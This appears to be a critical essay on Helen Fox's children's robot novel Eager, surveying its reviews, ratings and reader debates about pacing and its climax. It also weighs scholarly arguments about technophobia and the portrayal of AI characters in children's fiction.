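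The Kirkus reviewer, writing in May 2004, was less impressed by the pace. The reviewer opened by calling the novel "The Jetsons in a lightweight dystopia", after the 1960s American cartoon about a space-age family with a robot maid. The reviewer wrote that Eager's adventure "isn't thrilling", but found his discoveries about life thought-provoking and the conversations that lead to them amusing. A LibraryThing member also compared the book to *The Jetsons*, but as a compliment, and found "a lot of warmth and humor" in it.

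The Horn Book Guide, an American publication with short reviews of children's books, called Eager endearing, memorable and "occasionally poignant", in a review that a Goodreads member copied out. The most enthusiastic reviewer, at Kidsreads, thought *Eager* "a stunningly good novel", found the suspense hard to resist and the human and robot characters believable, and hoped for a sequel. Kirkus disagreed about the excitement, and Books for Keeps about the characters.

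Kirkus made a similar complaint about the plot of the sequel, *Eager's Nephew*, when the book reached America in 2006. The reviewer found its mysteries compelling but thought they resolved far too quickly, "leaving a sadly flat conclusion to an otherwise cute adventure".

### Awards and ratings

*Eager* was on the shortlist for the West Sussex Children's Book Award for 2005–2006. In the United States, it was a selection of the Junior Library Guild, which chooses new books for its subscribing libraries, according to a Pennsylvania library catalogue. LibraryCat also lists nominations for four state awards whose winners are chosen by schoolchildren: Washington's Sasquatch in 2007, the Massachusetts Children's Book Award in 2008, Connecticut's Nutmeg in 2009 and Hawaii's Nēnē in 2010. These nominations began the year after the American paperback came out. The paperback may have helped, since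 schools can afford more copies.

By March 2026 the novel had 1,139 ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 3.7 out of 5. About 62% of them were four or five stars, and 10% were one or two. On LibraryThing, 425 members had catalogued it by June 2026, and its average rating was 3.80. LibraryThing also lists Catalan, Spanish and Thai among the book's languages, so it has circulated more widely than its American publishing record suggests.

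The sequels have not done nearly as well. LibraryThing counts only 490 members for all three books together. Kathie Yang reread *Eager* in October 2024, enjoyed it as much as she had as a child, and only then discovered that it had sequels.

The Goodreads reviews are not a fair sample of the people who read the book for pleasure. Reviews from December 2015 and August 2016 follow the same template, with two professional reviews, a response to them and suggestions for classroom use, so they look like coursework for trainee teachers. Several others read like school assignments. People who have to finish a book sometimes give it a poor rating when other readers would have stopped reading without rating it, though a future teacher may also be kinder to it than a child would.

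### Which half is the dull one?

The most common complaint about *Eager* is that part of it drags, but readers disagree about which part. Sully Duffey, who gave it two stars out of five in October 2021, was bored by seven or eight chapters of the Bells' daily life and said that Eager isn't mentioned until about a third of the way in. The book also improved for Natalie Roldan, who thought it started slowly but was hooked before the middle, and for Amy, who said it picked up about halfway through.

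Other readers lost interest at about the point where Amy became interested. Michaela June thought the first third was the best and the rest got steadily less interesting. A reader called Amanda wrote in February 2019 that the suspense fizzled out about halfway through. Charlotte Neal suspected that Fox had got bored with writing the book by then, and Danielle Routh, who liked the book, quoted Neal's remark and agreed.

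Duffey is wrong that Eager goes unmentioned, since he is in the first sentence, but he then disappears for a long time. Ogden is still explaining his invention on pages 56 and 57 of a 280-page book, so Eager cannot have spent much time with the Bells in the first fifth. The first chapter, as Desertcart reprints it, has a talking house, a bad mood and a tureen of soup, but no danger. Fox wrote about both everyday life with robots and their rebellion, and this opening suits readers interested in the former but is slow for those waiting for the robots to rebel.

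Duffey also had trouble with the invented words. The first chapter has many, including liveball, a game Gavin plays at the learning centre, and "drybrain", his slang name for the house. But Fox usually gives a clue to their meaning. When Gavin says that his father's old-fashioned outfit lacks only a watch "instead of a jinn", readers can easily guess that a jinn is worn on the wrist.

The prose and the ideas seem to suit different ages. The Pennsylvania catalogue gives *Eager* a reading level of 5.0, about right for an American ten-year-old, and two Goodreads readers wanted it to be harder. But Terri thought there was "maybe a bit too much for middle schoolers" to think about. She listed more than twenty themes and found the plot so "stuffed" that it was confusing at times. A LibraryThing reader agreed that a lot was going on but thought "it all seemed to go together".

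### The climax

Readers who disliked the climax gave different reasons. Michaela June called it underwhelming, Danielle Routh thought it was rushed, and Richard, a lifelong science fiction reader looking for books for his grandchildren, found it a little simplistic. Jo, who read the book with her son, suspected that Fox was making room for a sequel. Natalie Roldan defended the ending because Eager finds the place in the family that he was looking for at the start.

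Charlotte Neal thought the whole plot about the BDC4s was unnecessary and that the climax should have been the death of Grumps. This would certainly suit the novel's main question better than a chase to a cliff, because Eager could hardly lose Grumps without thinking about whether he himself is alive. He can defeat the BDC4s without finding out anything about that.

However, Neal's version would need more rewriting than she suggests. By Janice's account, Grumps dies during an attempt to seize Eager, so his death is probably part of the plot Neal wants to cut. Fox could have let him wear out instead, but that would be a gentler death. The BDC4s are also a useful contrast to Eager. It might be better to keep the revolt but end it sooner, so that the loss of Grumps comes last.

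Neal's other complaint, that the human characters are one-dimensional, has more support. Emily Hepworth called the characters colourless, and Books for Keeps had made the same point more mildly. Cheryl disagreed in October 2022. She was pleased that the mean girl and the evil corporation turned out to be people too, only more self-centred and short-sighted than the heroes. Marcia does make up with Fleur in the end, which a stock mean girl would be less likely to do.

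### Dated or timely

Since *Eager* came out in 2003, readers have compared it with the technology around them. In May 2016, Terri thought much of what Fox predicted had arrived or was about to, which made the book feel "a bit dated". Less than three years later, Amanda called it "extremely relevant" when people were both afraid of AI and obsessed with it. In June 2020, Richard wrote that it was "not dated in any way".

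In a review from August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Rebecca found the story a little outdated by advances in robotics and AI but still a great exploration of sentience. In April 2024, Stephen expected it to stay current because AI had become one of the world's worries. That October, Kathie Yang joked that "kazuo ishiguro wants what helen fox has", presumably referring to *Klara and the Sun*, Ishiguro's 2021 novel about a robot companion.

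A handful of reviews can't show a trend, but these readers disagree less than they seem to. Terri and Rebecca were judging Fox's predictions about technology, while Amanda and Stephen were thinking about people's fears. Self-driving cars stop being exciting in a novel once real ones exist, but better machines have made more people ask whether a robot like Eager could feel.

### Is *Eager* hostile to technology?

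Several readers took the novel as a warning. Whitleigh Haney wrote in 2011 that if everything gets that advanced, "I hope I'm not around to see it!" This sort of reaction worries the scholar Noga Applebaum. In *Representations of Technology in Science Fiction for Young People* (2010), she drew on some 200 novels published between 1980 and 2008 and argued that most of them teach children to distrust technology.

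Applebaum traces this hostility to the myth of childhood innocence. Adults imagine that children belong with nature, so they see technology as corrupting them. Lydia Kokkola explains in her 2010 review for the International Research Society for Children's Literature that Applebaum also suspects a more practical motive: children often understand computers better than adults do, which threatens the adults' authority. Applebaum fears that the novels will put children off tools they will depend on later. Very few books in her survey treat technology as neutral or suggest that its value depends on how people use it.

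Applebaum's argument partly fits *Eager*, which was published in the period she covers. Robots have taken the city dwellers' jobs, and the most advanced model on the market turns on its owners. Her first chapter, on technology and nature, is called "But Only God Can Make a Tree", and one of Fox's characters tells Eager that he is not alive in the way trees are.

Fox gently makes fun of Mrs Bell's distrust of machines. In the first chapter, Gavin decides not to tell his mother that the house screeched in his ear, because she might go back to alarm clocks or, worse, offer to wake him herself. He is annoyed with the house but would still rather be woken by it than by her. The adult is nervous of technology and the child is comfortable with it, much as in Applebaum's account of real families, but Fox takes Gavin's side.

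Applebaum's second chapter is about novels that set the humanities against technology, as if the arts had to protect human values from machines. Fox doesn't oppose the two. Gavin and Eager learn philosophy from a simulation of Socrates on the gobetween, and the robot is at least as interested as the boy.

The ending also counts against the charge of technophobia. After the robot revolt, a scientist takes over LifeCorp and Mr Bell wonders about making every robot like Eager, who saved the day. A technophobic novel might have had the family give up robots instead. One could reply that Eager is a single, carefully raised prototype, while the robots people can buy are dangerous. But that is more a reason to distrust LifeCorp than technology, since Ogden's robot is at least as advanced as the company's. On this reading, *Eager* is one of the few books in which a technology's worth depends on how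 people use it.

Haney still finished the book hoping not to see such a future, so even a fairly balanced novel can leave a reader frightened. Kokkola, who found Applebaum's case convincing, trusted children to consider the alternatives before accepting a book's message. Shannon, another Goodreads reader, considered them in 2012, when the book made her wonder what is artificial about a robot that can think and learn on its own.

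Western culture has long relied on pairs of opposites such as natural and artificial, organic and technological, or real and virtual. In *The Struggle to be Human in a Posthuman World*, Bradford, Mallan and colleagues (2008) argue that children's fiction has begun to respond to the possibility that these distinctions will no longer hold. Fox's series fits their argument better as it goes on. The first novel keeps organisms and machines distinct, though it gives feelings to both. By the third, Eager has made friends with Dulcie, who is both organism and machine.

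### Beyond Pinocchio

In *The Evolution of AI Characters in Children's Literature*, Hamilton and Piper (2025) describe a gradual move away from what they call the "Pinocchio paradigm", in which an artificial being tries to become human or to win human approval. They argue that newer characters are more likely to develop identities of their own, though people remain the standard. They discuss three other novels, published between 2008 and 2020, so what follows applies their terms to *Eager*.

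Eager resembles Pinocchio in wanting a place in a human family. He works for the Bells, worries that they are using him and stays once they reassure him. He also proves his worth by rescuing a human. Hamilton and Piper complain that Rex, the hero of Lester del Rey's *Runaway Robot* (1965), earns his freedom but comes under heavy pressure to help create a new line of robot servants. Mr Bell's idea of making all robots like Eager could easily lead to the same thing.

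Eager asks whether he is alive, but no reader or reviewer describes him trying to become human. He fears his own death for reasons that apply to robots, and in the third book his greatest dream is to have robot friends. These traits put him on the newer side of Hamilton and Piper's divide, though he first appeared five years before the earliest of the three novels they study. They chose those novels for being innovative, so their article can't show how common such characters were before or since.

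Their criticism of Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot* (2016) applies even more closely to Fox's work. Brown's heroine, Roz, learns to care for others, but the other robots who arrive are aggressive and are destroyed without any chance to develop as she did, which leaves her as the one good robot. Fox had already sent the BDC4s over a cliff in much the same way. But Eager is less of an exception than Roz, because readers also like Grumps, who gets to describe his own troubles.

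Hamilton and Piper also propose a test for such books, modelled on the Bechdel test, in which two women in a film must talk to each other about something other than a man. In their version, two AI characters must talk to each other about something other than humanity. *Eager* may pass on its second page or so, when the house looks into the kitchen and finds Grumps chopping something and talking to the kettle, but Fox doesn't report what they say. A later conversation, in which the house tells Grumps that the family want to replace him, is clearly about humans, though it is likely to matter more to Grumps than his conversation with the kettle. The test is useful for identifying robots who never meet another robot, but it doesn't measure whether a conversation matters to them.

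In Fox's first novel, the robots who act together are the villains, the BDC4s. They hold secret meetings, and Eager stops them. Mert Arık's Turkish children's novel *Robonlar* treats cooperation between robots very differently, according to Küçüköz Aydemir (2025) in *The Subjectivity of Robots and the Critique of Anthropocentrism*. Its discarded robots become conscious after people mistreat them, make friends in a scrapyard and escape by combining their abilities. Eager also fears being scrapped, but he takes his fear to Socrates and relies on one kind family.
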